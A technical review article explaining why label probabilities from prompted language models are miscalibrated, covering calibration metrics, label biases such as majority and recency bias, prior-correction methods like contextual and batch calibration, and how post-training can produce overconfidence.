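# Miscalibrated label probabilities in prompted language models, and what combining several prompts can fix

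## What a label probability is and when it is calibrated

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities let the model work as a classifier, a program that sorts items into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or safe and unsafe images. The user writes a prompt that states the task, adds the item, and checks which class name is most likely to come next. This requires no training, which makes the method attractive when labelled data are scarce or the list of classes keeps changing.

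Along with a class, the user gets a number that looks like a degree of confidence, but it is often wrong by a wide margin. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) tested three small models with public weights on eight classification tasks. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model. For Google's Gemini-2.5-flash, the gap was 12 points on four of the tasks. Rewording a prompt also changes the number, so an obvious remedy is to combine the answers from several prompts. How much this can help depends on why the probabilities are wrong.

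### From a prompt to a label probability

One prompt in *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), a study mainly of OpenAI's GPT-3, contains two short labelled reviews, "Subpar acting" marked Negative and "Beautiful film" marked Positive. It ends with a third review, "Amazing.", followed by "Sentiment:" with the label left blank. The model returns a probability for every token that could come next.

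Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it puts 0.54 on "Positive" and 0.06 on "Negative". The other 0.40 goes to line breaks and to words like "Great" that name no class. The user keeps the two label words, drops the rest, and rescales so that the two sum to one:

label probability of Positive = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90

With more than two classes, the denominator is the sum of all the label words' probabilities. A few-shot prompt includes a few worked examples; the prompt here has two. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, with no examples.

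Much of the theory uses log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of probabilities, with natural logarithms. A label probability of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.2, 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and 0.10 has log-odds of −2.2. With two labels, the log-odds are the log-probability of "Positive" minus that of "Negative", so any probability the model gave to other words cancels out. On this scale, a consistent preference for one label is a constant that can be added or subtracted.

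Some services return only the most likely tokens, so the user has to work with those. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) describes taking the top 20 and rescaling their probabilities over the allowed answers. Labels can also be several tokens long. In five-way sentiment classification, "very positive" and "very negative" begin with the same token, so the first position cannot separate them. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared ways to handle this on eleven open models and five datasets. One is to add up the log-probabilities of a label's tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Longer labels then tend to score lower because each extra token adds another negative log-probability, so some researchers divide the sum by the label's length. Replacing the labels with single letters avoids the problem but lowered accuracy by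 3 to 6 points on average.

The first token may also be part of a preamble rather than a label. To avoid this, Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, wrote 15 prompts that all require the answer to start with the label. They then rescaled the probabilities of the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens as above.

### Calibration and how to measure it

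A classifier is calibrated if the labels to which it gives probability p are correct a fraction p of the time. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter. Of the messages that the filter gives a 70% chance of being spam, 70% should be spam. Checking this takes many messages, because a single harmless one is consistent with a 70% chance of spam.

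The most familiar measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, where confidence means the probability of the chosen label. In each group she takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of correct predictions. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − confidence|

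If a model makes 100 predictions at 0.90 and 75 of them are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.15. If it makes no other predictions, its expected calibration error (ECE) is also 0.15. With another 300 predictions at 0.60, of which 180 are right, the new predictions have no gap and ECE drops to 0.0375, although the gap at 0.90 is still 0.15.

ECE alone is a poor guide, for reasons more basic than dilution. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability aggregation in time-series*, imagine a forecaster in a region where it rains on 45% of days who announces a 45% chance of rain every day. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing every prediction with the average of all the predictions never raises ECE and often lowers it. This happens because overestimates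 cancel underestimates when all the cases are in one group, whereas ECE with many groups takes the absolute value of each group's gap before adding them up. A forecaster who reports the true probability of every event can therefore score worse than one who repeats a single number.

Weng and colleagues tested seven models that read images and text on two safety benchmarks. They compared the average of their 15 prompts with a constant 0.403, the share of unsafe items in one benchmark's training data. The constant had an ECE of about 0.02 on that benchmark's test set and 0.03 on the other, while the prompt average had 0.11 and 0.16. But a constant cannot rank items, so its AUC, the chance that a random unsafe item scores above a random safe one (a tie counts as half), is 0.5. The prompt average had an AUC of 0.731.

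ECE can also be zero when a model is biased towards one label. Suppose a model predicts Positive 100 times at 0.80 and is right 70 times, then predicts Negative 100 times at 0.80 and is right 90 times. ECE pools all 200 predictions because they have the same confidence, and it is zero because 80% of them are right. Yet in both groups the model's probability for Positive is ten percentage points too high. Silva Filho and colleagues treat calibration of the chosen label and calibration of each class as equivalent when there are two classes, but in this example only the chosen label is calibrated.

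Log loss and the Brier score avoid these problems. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability of a class and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0 (some definitions sum over both classes, which doubles it). Lower is better on both, and the average score is best only when the model reports the true probability. For the 100 predictions at 0.90 with 75 right, log loss is 0.65, close to the 0.69 from always reporting 0.50. Reporting 0.75 would have lowered it to 0.56. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average, while the Brier score for a single case is at most 1.

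*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which half of the inputs have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. It shows that a constant prediction of 0.5 is calibrated but uninformative. The table extends the same arithmetic to two distorted predictors.

| What the predictor reports | ECE | Log loss | Brier score | AUC |
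|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 0 | 0.325 | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 for every input | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| True log-odds doubled | 0.088 | 0.452 | 0.098 | 0.90 |
| True log-odds plus 1.1 | 0.107 | 0.382 | 0.103 | 0.90 |

Doubling or shifting the log-odds does not change AUC, because the cases stay in the same order. For the same reason, a correction that preserves the order cannot improve AUC. Such a correction can completely repair the last two predictors, but it cannot help the constant predictor, which gives both kinds of input the same probability.

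Cook and Song use AUC slightly differently, to mean the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. Label probabilities scored 0.74 to 0.77. Confidence stated by the model, or estimated by sampling repeatedly and counting how often each answer appears, scored 0.57 to 0.66. Yet confidence stated on a five-step verbal scale had the best calibration, and Cook and Song advise against choosing a method on calibration alone. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrate to Discriminate*, had already reported a related failure, in which few-shot prompting gives right and wrong answers the same confidence and ECE does not detect this.

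### Who relies on these probabilities

If a platform's label probabilities are calibrated, it can choose a threshold for filtering content based on how bad each kind of error is. Silva Filho and colleagues note that if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the platform should flag only content that scores above 0.8. But if only 75% of posts that score 0.90 are harmful, this rule removes them even though their actual chance of being harmful is below 0.8.

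Others use the probability to decide which items a person should check. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested this with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability for each label. On an empathy task, 78% of items had confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38.3% of those items were labeled correctly. Anyone who sent only the low-confidence items to human readers would have accepted many wrong labels. On most of the other tasks, labels with high confidence were at least somewhat more accurate.

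*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) examines whether social scientists who label text by machine can improve their later statistics by keeping the full probability instead of only the top label. For example, if 1,000 posts each have a 0.6 probability of being hostile, counting top labels gives 1,000 hostile posts. Adding up the probabilities gives 600, which is about right only if the probabilities are calibrated.

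### Two meanings of "calibration"

Zhao and colleagues called their method contextual calibration. They explain in a footnote that they mean calibration in the sense of zeroing a voltmeter or weighing scale that reads too high, not matching confidence to accuracy. The method estimates the model's preference for each label from an input with no content, such as "N/A", and divides that preference out. Prior correction is a clearer name for this family of methods.

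One of their sentiment prompts shows the effect of the zeroing. GPT-3 assigned Positive such high probabilities that the usual cut-off of 0.50 produced many false positives, whereas a cut-off of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 gives the same labels as keeping it at 0.50 and subtracting 0.75 from every log-odds. The subtraction lowers a Positive probability of 0.60 to 0.41, which changes the review's label, but lowers 0.99 only to 0.98. If reviews at that level are labelled correctly 85% of the time, the correction has raised accuracy but left the confident predictions nearly as overconfident as before.

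Temperature scaling is the reverse case. It divides all the label scores by one number fitted on labelled data. With two labels, this divides the log-odds by that number without changing their sign, so the chosen label stays the same. For the model with 75 right answers out of 100, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.75, which matches the model's accuracy and leaves that accuracy unchanged.

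A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better probabilities. Dhar and colleagues write that prior corrections "target accuracy rather than calibration", and they found that extra worked examples in the prompt usually raised accuracy but improved ECE only mildly. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, tracks how often a model predicts the positive class, a rate that "is not itself a measure of probabilistic calibration". Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that probabilities can be miscalibrated even when their average equals the base rate, because errors at high and low probabilities can offset each other. When a constant tilt is the only fault, the same correction can improve both accuracy and calibration, as in the last row of the table, where subtracting 1.1 restores the true probabilities.

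Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025) show in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* that many prior-correction methods only shift the decision threshold in log-odds, which cannot correct reversed scores. In their example, a model with reversed scores has an accuracy of 30%. The best threshold raises it to 50%, no better than guessing, while a rule that can also reverse the scores reaches 80%.

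### A simple model of what goes wrong

For two classes, one line can hold all the faults under discussion. For prompt k and a given input:

log-odds from prompt k = slope × true log-odds + shared offset + offset of prompt k + noise

The true log-odds are the log-odds of the share of such inputs that are positive. A slope above one makes probabilities too extreme in both directions. The shared offset shifts every prompt towards the same label, and each prompt adds an offset of its own. The noise differs from input to input, even under one prompt. For example, if the true probability is 0.70, the true log-odds are 0.85. With a slope of 2, a shared offset of 0.5, a prompt offset of −0.3 and noise of 0.4, the reported log-odds are 2 × 0.85 + 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.3, so the user sees a probability of 0.91.

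This straight-line model is only an illustration, since real errors may not be linear. It has precedents in work on human forecasters. Satopää and colleagues modelled the log-odds of political forecasts by 2,365 people as a multiple of the true log-odds plus noise. In their model, a multiple above one indicates an overconfident group. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, added a separate bias for each expert and a measure of how correlated the experts' errors are. His coefficient is applied to the forecast to correct it, so a value below one indicates overconfidence. Gundem and colleagues likewise start from the model's log-odds and fit a slope and an offset to recover the true log-odds.

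The terms are harder to tell apart in data than in theory. Suppose every input has a true probability of 0.5, the slope is one, there are no offsets, and noise pushes each log-odds to 2.2 or −2.2 at random. Confidence is then 0.90 on every input, but accuracy is 50%. Judged from that single prompt, the model looks grossly overconfident, even though the noise causes the gap and the slope is correct.

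Researchers who blame label preferences attribute miscalibration mostly to the offsets, while those who find overconfidence under every prompt attribute it mostly to the slope. Those who blame wording attribute it to whatever changes between prompts, especially the noise.

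## The view that prompts tilt models towards certain labels

Prompted models often rank items well but choose one label far too often. If the prompt and the label words add the same constant to the log-odds of every item, anyone who can estimate that constant can subtract it without labelled data. The main experiments behind this view, published between 2021 and 2024, measured accuracy or similar scores, so they are better evidence about why models choose wrong labels than about why the probabilities are wrong.

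### Three biases in GPT-3

The early evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested a small version of GPT-3 on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences in which positive and negative are about equally common. They drew ten sets of four labelled examples and measured the model's accuracy with each set in every possible order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With two examples in the prompt, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative one came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

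They traced these swings to three biases. The first is majority label bias, a tendency to predict whichever label is most common among the examples. This bias explains why adding an example can lower accuracy. On DBPedia, which sorts texts into 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model kept repeating the only label in the prompt. The bias also affects tasks without fixed classes. When the prompt contained four fact questions with their answers, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of those four, although only 24.7% should have.

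Recency bias is a tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the bias towards the most frequent label. After three Positive examples followed by one Negative, nearly 90% of the predictions were Negative. On the fact questions, the model repeated the first two example answers about 8 percentage points too often, and the last two 14 and 16 points too often.

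Common token bias comes from the label words themselves. The 14 DBPedia topics are equally common in the data, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, a label word's frequency on the web correlated with how often the model chose it (correlation 0.67).

The first two biases depend on which examples a prompt contains and in what order, so they can push the model's prediction towards Positive with one prompt and towards Negative with another. Averaging over several prompts could cancel much of this effect. Common token bias pushes predictions in the same direction for every prompt that uses the same label words, so averaging over those prompts does not remove it.

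### Good rankings with the wrong cut-off

If an offset is the main fault, the model's scores should still put the items in the right order. The sentiment prompt fits this, since it reaches 94% accuracy once the cut-off moves from 0.50 to 0.68, but it is a single prompt. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) reports a more systematic test on SST-2 with GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each prompt had four examples, and the test covered many orders and many mixtures of labels, from all negative to all positive.

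AUC was typically above 0.95 and barely changed from prompt to prompt, while the average F1 hardly reached 0.8 and varied a great deal. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both what share of the items given a label deserve it and what share of the items that deserve it receive it. (Macro-F1, which several of these papers use, averages F1 over classes.) These results are the best evidence for the offset view, because an offset would have exactly this effect. It leaves the order of the items alone but moves many of them to the wrong side of a fixed cut-off.

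The paper states the idea with Bayes' rule, which splits a label probability into two factors:

p(label | text) ∝ p(label) × p(text | label)

The first factor is the model's estimate of how common each label is, which the prompt distorts. The second is how typical the text is of each label, and the paper argues that the model estimates this roughly correctly. The correction multiplies each label's probability by the label's true share, divides it by the model's estimate of that share, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With two classes, this adds the same constant to the log-odds for every text.

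High AUC does not show that the second factor is right, because AUC would be just as high if the slope were far above one. The paper acknowledges this in its section on limitations. The experiment therefore explains why so many labels were wrong, but does not show whether the probabilities would be calibrated once the offset was removed.

### Contextual calibration step by step

To estimate the offset, Zhao and colleagues took the prompt with "Subpar acting" and "Beautiful film" as its two examples and put "N/A" where the new review would go. An unbiased model should return 0.50 for each label. GPT-3 returned 0.618 for Positive and 0.382 for Negative. Contextual calibration divides each label probability by the corresponding number for "N/A":

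corrected score of a label = p(label | review) / p(label | "N/A")

The predicted label is the one with the highest score, and rescaling the scores to sum to one turns them into probabilities. For example, a review with a raw Positive probability of 0.70 scores 0.70 / 0.618 = 1.13 for Positive and 0.30 / 0.382 = 0.79 for Negative, so its corrected Positive probability is 1.13 / (1.13 + 0.79) = 0.59. The correction subtracts 0.48 from every review's log-odds, which lowers this review's from 0.85 to 0.37. A review now needs a raw Positive probability above 0.618 to be classified as positive.

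In their experiments, they averaged the label probabilities for three inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a hidden word. The table gives some of their results for the largest GPT-3 model. AGNews sorts news articles into four topics, TREC sorts questions into six types, and RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
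|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 0 | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| AGNews | 0 | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| TREC | 0 | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| RTE | 0 | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| RTE | 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| SST-2 | 8 | 95.6% | 95.3% |

The gains are large where the model started far below its achievable accuracy, and absent where it was already close to it. RTE did not improve either, although its raw accuracy was not far above chance. One likely reason is that the scores barely separated the two classes, which changing the cut-off cannot fix. The correction also made results less dependent on the choice of examples. With four examples on AGNews, the standard deviation of accuracy across sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3.

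The choice of empty input affects accuracy more than the idea suggests. On SST-2 with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A", and 79.4% with "the man." If these inputs were all free of content, they would give the same estimate.

### When synonyms share an answer's probability

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes another way label words distort the result. In one example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options. This leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", the correct option, so "Puddle" can score higher.

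The same can happen to class names. Suppose the correct probabilities for a review are 0.60 positive and 0.40 negative, but the model gives half of the positive share to words like "Great". "Positive" then has 0.30 against 0.40 for "Negative", and rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives "Positive" 0.43. This lowers its log-odds by 0.69. Adding a single constant to the log-odds can correct every review only if the same fraction is lost on each one.

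Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the answer's probability without the question:

score of an answer = p(answer | question) / p(answer | a short neutral phrase)

For the bath question, the neutral phrase is "? the answer is:". A rare expression like "Whirlpool bath" is unlikely after that phrase, so even a small probability after the real question gives it a high score. The calculation is the same as in contextual calibration, except that it also works when the answers differ from one question to the next. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the method gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 86.7% of the datasets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. It lowered accuracy on ARC Easy, another science test, from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many correct answers there are stock phrases, and the division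 penalises phrases that are likely even after the neutral phrase.

To check that synonyms were the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a cause-and-effect test. The normal version compares the probabilities of "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The reversed version compares the probability of "the bar closed" after each option. The scored text is then the same for both options, so an option can no longer lose probability because of its wording. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to about −20 in the normal version but left it near −12 in the reversed one.

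They conclude that competition between wordings is the main reason plain probabilities do badly. Their accuracy figures are less clear. Plain scoring improved on the reversed test in four of the eight models, tied in one and got worse in three, including the largest, where accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The sentences in the reversed version are less natural, which may explain part of this.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that synonyms cannot change the chosen answer when the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if "Whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other words. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45.

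When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, this condition ruled out any effect in at least 95% of cases for models trained to follow instructions. For models that did better when they saw the options, dividing by the answer's prior probability generally lowered accuracy. Synonyms are therefore unlikely to change which label a model chooses when the prompt names the labels, but they can still distort that label's probability. In the bath example, rescaling gives "Whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.61, but it would have only 0.55 if the missing 0.10 belonged to "Puddle".

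Longer labels also tend to score lower, which tilts models towards shorter ones. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends prior correction to this bias by estimating the model's preference for the entire label.

### Better estimates of the preference

Later methods still subtract the tilt but estimate it differently. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that the subject matter of a task can itself create a tilt. They tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on tweets split nearly evenly between hateful and neutral. When they replaced the tweet with random English words, the model favored neither label. When they used random words from the tweets instead, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. Contextual calibration misses this tilt because it replaces the tweet with "N/A", which does not come from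 the tweets' vocabulary.

Their method, domain-context calibration, pools the words of the unlabelled texts and randomly draws as many words as an average text contains. It repeats this 20 times and averages the label probabilities. On three difficult tweet datasets, GPT-3 without examples had an average macro-F1 of 51.5 with no correction. Contextual calibration lowered this to 36.2 because it estimated the offset poorly, while domain-context calibration raised it to 61.4.

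Calibrating with random words can also lower accuracy. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) used QNLI, a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two match, and the model leans towards saying that the sentence answers the question. Contextual calibration reduced the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.20% to 56.86%, and calibration with random task words reduced it to 65.62%.

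Batch calibration uses real inputs instead. It averages each label's log-score over a batch of unlabelled items and subtracts that average. Suppose four reviews have log-odds of 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the model calls them all positive. Subtracting their mean of 2 leaves 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so two of the reviews are now labelled negative. On QNLI, batch calibration gave an accuracy of 82.45%, slightly better than no correction. But on a test of whether two questions mean the same, it lowered the accuracy of the larger PaLM 2-L from 82.57% to 79.56%.

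When labelled data are available, Zhou and colleagues also choose how much of the average to subtract. This raised the mean accuracy of PaLM 2-S across 13 tasks only from 74.3% to 75.3%, so the plain average was close to the best constant to subtract for most tasks.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* proposes a method, generative calibration, that requires no unlabelled inputs. The model continues the few-shot prompt with 100 new inputs of the same kind, and the researcher averages the label probabilities for them. In one illustration with two positive examples in the prompt, the average probability of Positive was 0.96. The generated texts resemble real task inputs more closely than "N/A" does, but the model has to generate a new set for every prompt.

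| Method | Estimated preference for a label | Data needed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-context calibration | Mean label probability over 20 strings of random task words | Unlabelled task texts | Average macro-F1 up 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3 on a suite of up to 24 datasets |
| Batch calibration | Mean log-score over real inputs | About 10 unlabelled inputs | Mean accuracy on 13 tasks up from 66.20% to 74.41% (PaLM 2-S) and from 75.16% to 81.09% (PaLM 2-L) |
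| Generative calibration | Mean label probability over 100 generated inputs | The examples in the prompt | Macro-F1 up by as much as 27 points, in tests of 12 models on 12 tasks |

Prototypical calibration, by Han and colleagues, sorts the model's outputs for unlabelled inputs into one cluster per class and labels each new item by its cluster. Unlike a constant correction, this allows a curved boundary between classes. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the method needed more than 500 inputs before its results settled, and it sometimes assigned the clusters badly. On one yes/no task, it reduced the accuracy of PaLM 2-L from 90.02% to an average of 64.40%.

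### What the corrections assume

Corrections that subtract a constant usually aim for a model that favours no label overall. That aim is right only if the classes are equally common. Suppose 10% of posts are harmful and a model is perfectly calibrated, so its average probability of "harmful" is 0.10. Dividing by the average label probabilities turns a correct 0.50 into 0.90, because 0.50 / 0.10 = 5 for harmful and 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56 for harmless. The correction has removed accurate information about how rare harmful posts are.

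Someone who knows the true label shares can multiply them back in, as the Bayes formula requires. Estimating them from unlabelled data is harder. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* reports that two standard methods gave estimates too unstable to use.

A second assumption is that one constant fits every input. Fei and colleagues found that long random strings worked best for correcting predictions on long texts, and short strings for short texts, which suggests that the offset varies with length. It can also vary with the examples in the prompt, because some systems choose new examples for each query, usually the most similar ones available, and majority and recency bias then change from query to query. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a fixed estimate misses this variation, while a separate estimate for each query can take too much computation.

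The third limit is that even a perfect estimate of the offset leaves the slope unchanged, because these methods only move the decision threshold, as Gundem and colleagues showed. If the slope is 2 and the true probability is 0.70, removing the offset exactly still leaves a reported probability of 0.84.

### How often a correction helps

Results averaged over a few prompts can hide how risky a correction is for any single prompt. In *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 zero-shot prompts for each of 13 datasets and ran them on ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters. For each dataset, they counted how many prompts had a higher F1 after correction.

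Contextual calibration made more than half of the prompts worse on 7 of the 13 datasets. Dividing by the answer's probability without the question had similar results. The setting was less favourable than in the original papers. Contextual calibration was designed mainly for few-shot prompts, and for the division, Yang and colleagues used an empty input, whereas Holtzman and colleagues had written a neutral phrase for each task.

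Dividing by the mean label probability over the unlabelled inputs, which is close to batch calibration, improved more than half of the prompts on each of the 13 datasets and nearly every prompt on 7 of them. This strongly supports the claim that a constant tilt is common in these models, and suggests that poor estimates caused many of the earlier failures. But Yang and colleagues had left out datasets where always choosing the most common label would score well, and assuming equal classes does the most harm on those datasets.

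### The biases in newer models

*Beyond Performance* (2024) measured label bias in ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks. Substantial bias remained in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, when prompts included examples, and after existing corrections. A new correction proposed in the paper reduced the bias sharply.

Examples still shift the balance between labels in some later commercial models. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash identify students' learning styles from their conversations. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o recognised 112 of 114 "sensing" learners and none of the 39 "intuitive" ones. On another pair of styles, adding examples reversed which label it favoured. We cannot tell from these counts of chosen labels whether a better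 cut-off would have helped, because a model that cannot tell the two groups apart would produce the same pattern.

A cleaner experiment changed only the labels of the examples. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They showed it four example verdicts, then had it judge 200 answers from each of two datasets. Human readers accepted 56.5% and 63.5% of these answers. With three Yes examples and one No, the model accepted 86.0% and 83.0%. With one Yes and three No, it accepted 58.0% and 64.0%, close to the human rates.

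A simple majority label bias should have pushed acceptance down in the second case. Ahmad and colleagues suggest the model already leans towards Yes, so the No examples must first cancel that lean. But with two examples of each kind, the model's acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human rate, which leaves little to cancel. There was also only one set of examples for each imbalance, and the set with three Yes verdicts contained a different mix of questions. The direction of the effect is convincing for Yes, but confirming the lack of an effect for No would take more sets.

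Evidence on the effect of example order is mixed. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial and open models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a five-way sentiment task with 25 examples. Across four orders of the examples, between 10% and 33% of predictions changed at least once, depending on the model, so a single reordering would change fewer. Reversing the numbers that stood for the classes, so that 5 meant very negative instead of very positive, changed 8.5% to 19.5% of predictions.

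These figures count changes in opposite directions equally, so they measure instability, which need not come from a constant tilt towards one label. Contextual calibration should remove a fixed preference for one number, but in follow-up experiments it did not reduce the effect of reversing the numbers. This suggests that much of the effect differs from input to input.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), most order effects were small. The main exception was OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. When it had to answer yes or no, the order of the options shifted its answers by up to 23.3 points towards the option listed last. When it restated its view in its own words, its answers shifted by 15.8 points towards the option listed first. The same model can therefore have opposite offsets depending on how it is asked.

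The clearest counter-evidence comes from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which compares accuracy on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, before and after shuffling the answer options. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before and 98.7% after, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were equally stable. However, such a test would miss most tilts. An offset changes an answer only when the evidence for that answer is weaker than the offset, and a model that gets nearly everything right has few answers with such weak evidence. Classifiers are often needed for borderline content, where weak evidence is much more common.

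*Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, found that the order of examples mattered most in two-class prompts with few examples, and that the effect became marginal as more examples were added. The rate of false alarms also varied with which label was nearest the query.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) partly explains why prompts tilt models towards certain labels. It identifies 24 attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text, that limit recency bias. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model favoured whichever label came last. With the heads active and twelve examples in the prompt, it had no overall preference for early or late labels. Predictions on individual prompts still shifted, for half of them by more than one unit on the natural-log scale. A one-unit shift in log-odds is enough to turn a probability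 of 0.50 into 0.73.

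## The view that models are overconfident whatever the prompt

Prior correction does not change a slope above one, so the probabilities stay too extreme in both directions. If every prompt shares that slope, averaging over prompts will not remove it. The user has to move the probabilities towards the middle, and normally needs labelled data to know how far.

The best-supported explanation for this overconfidence is post-training, which turns a base model (one that only predicts text) into an assistant that follows instructions. Other explanations are that users rescale the probability over the allowed labels, read it at a position where the model would have written something else, or read it after a chain of reasoning has already settled the answer.

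### What each kind of training rewards

A base model learns by minimising log loss on the next token. Suppose the model gives a certain word a probability of 0.70 in places where the word comes next only 60% of the time. If we count only whether that word appears, the model's average loss in those places is 0.696. The loss would be 0.673 if the model gave the word a probability of 0.60, so training pushes the probability down towards the true frequency.

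Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, turned this intuition into a theorem. A model's confidence is calibrated exactly when no rule of the form "wherever confidence is 0.70, lower it to 0.60" would reduce its log loss. The rest of their argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that training makes every improvement that is easy to learn, and that the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it writes anything. Single-token labels easily meet the second condition, since the first token is the answer. The argument covers only text that resembles the training data, so it does not rule out the biases toward particular labels that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, itself a base model.

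Post-training often replaces log loss with a reward for answers that people prefer or that an automatic checker accepts. Take a group of similar questions with two possible answers, where the first is right 60% of the time. If the model gives the first answer with probability q and earns one point whenever it is right, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Reward is highest at q = 1, when the model always gives the first answer. The probability it assigns to that answer therefore rises to 1, while its accuracy stays at 60%.

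Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting away from its starting point, which stops it short of certainty. With the standard penalty, of strength β, the best trade-off is

new log-odds = old log-odds + (difference in expected reward) / β

If the first answer's old probability p was calibrated, the difference in expected reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. With β = 0.5, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.69, 0.70 becomes 0.84, and 0.90 becomes 0.98. The log-odds grow by factors of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.7, which is close to multiplying them by a constant. The calculation is idealised, since real rewards depend on more than correctness and real training does not reach the optimum.

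Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than the third. That version was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it was badly miscalibrated. This result matches the theory's prediction, but it comes from a single family of models. The experiment also measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and counting how many agreed, rather than by using label probabilities.

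### Before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models, which had 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. Changing the last option to "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. So a base model can be calibrated on ordinary options and still be biased against a particular one.

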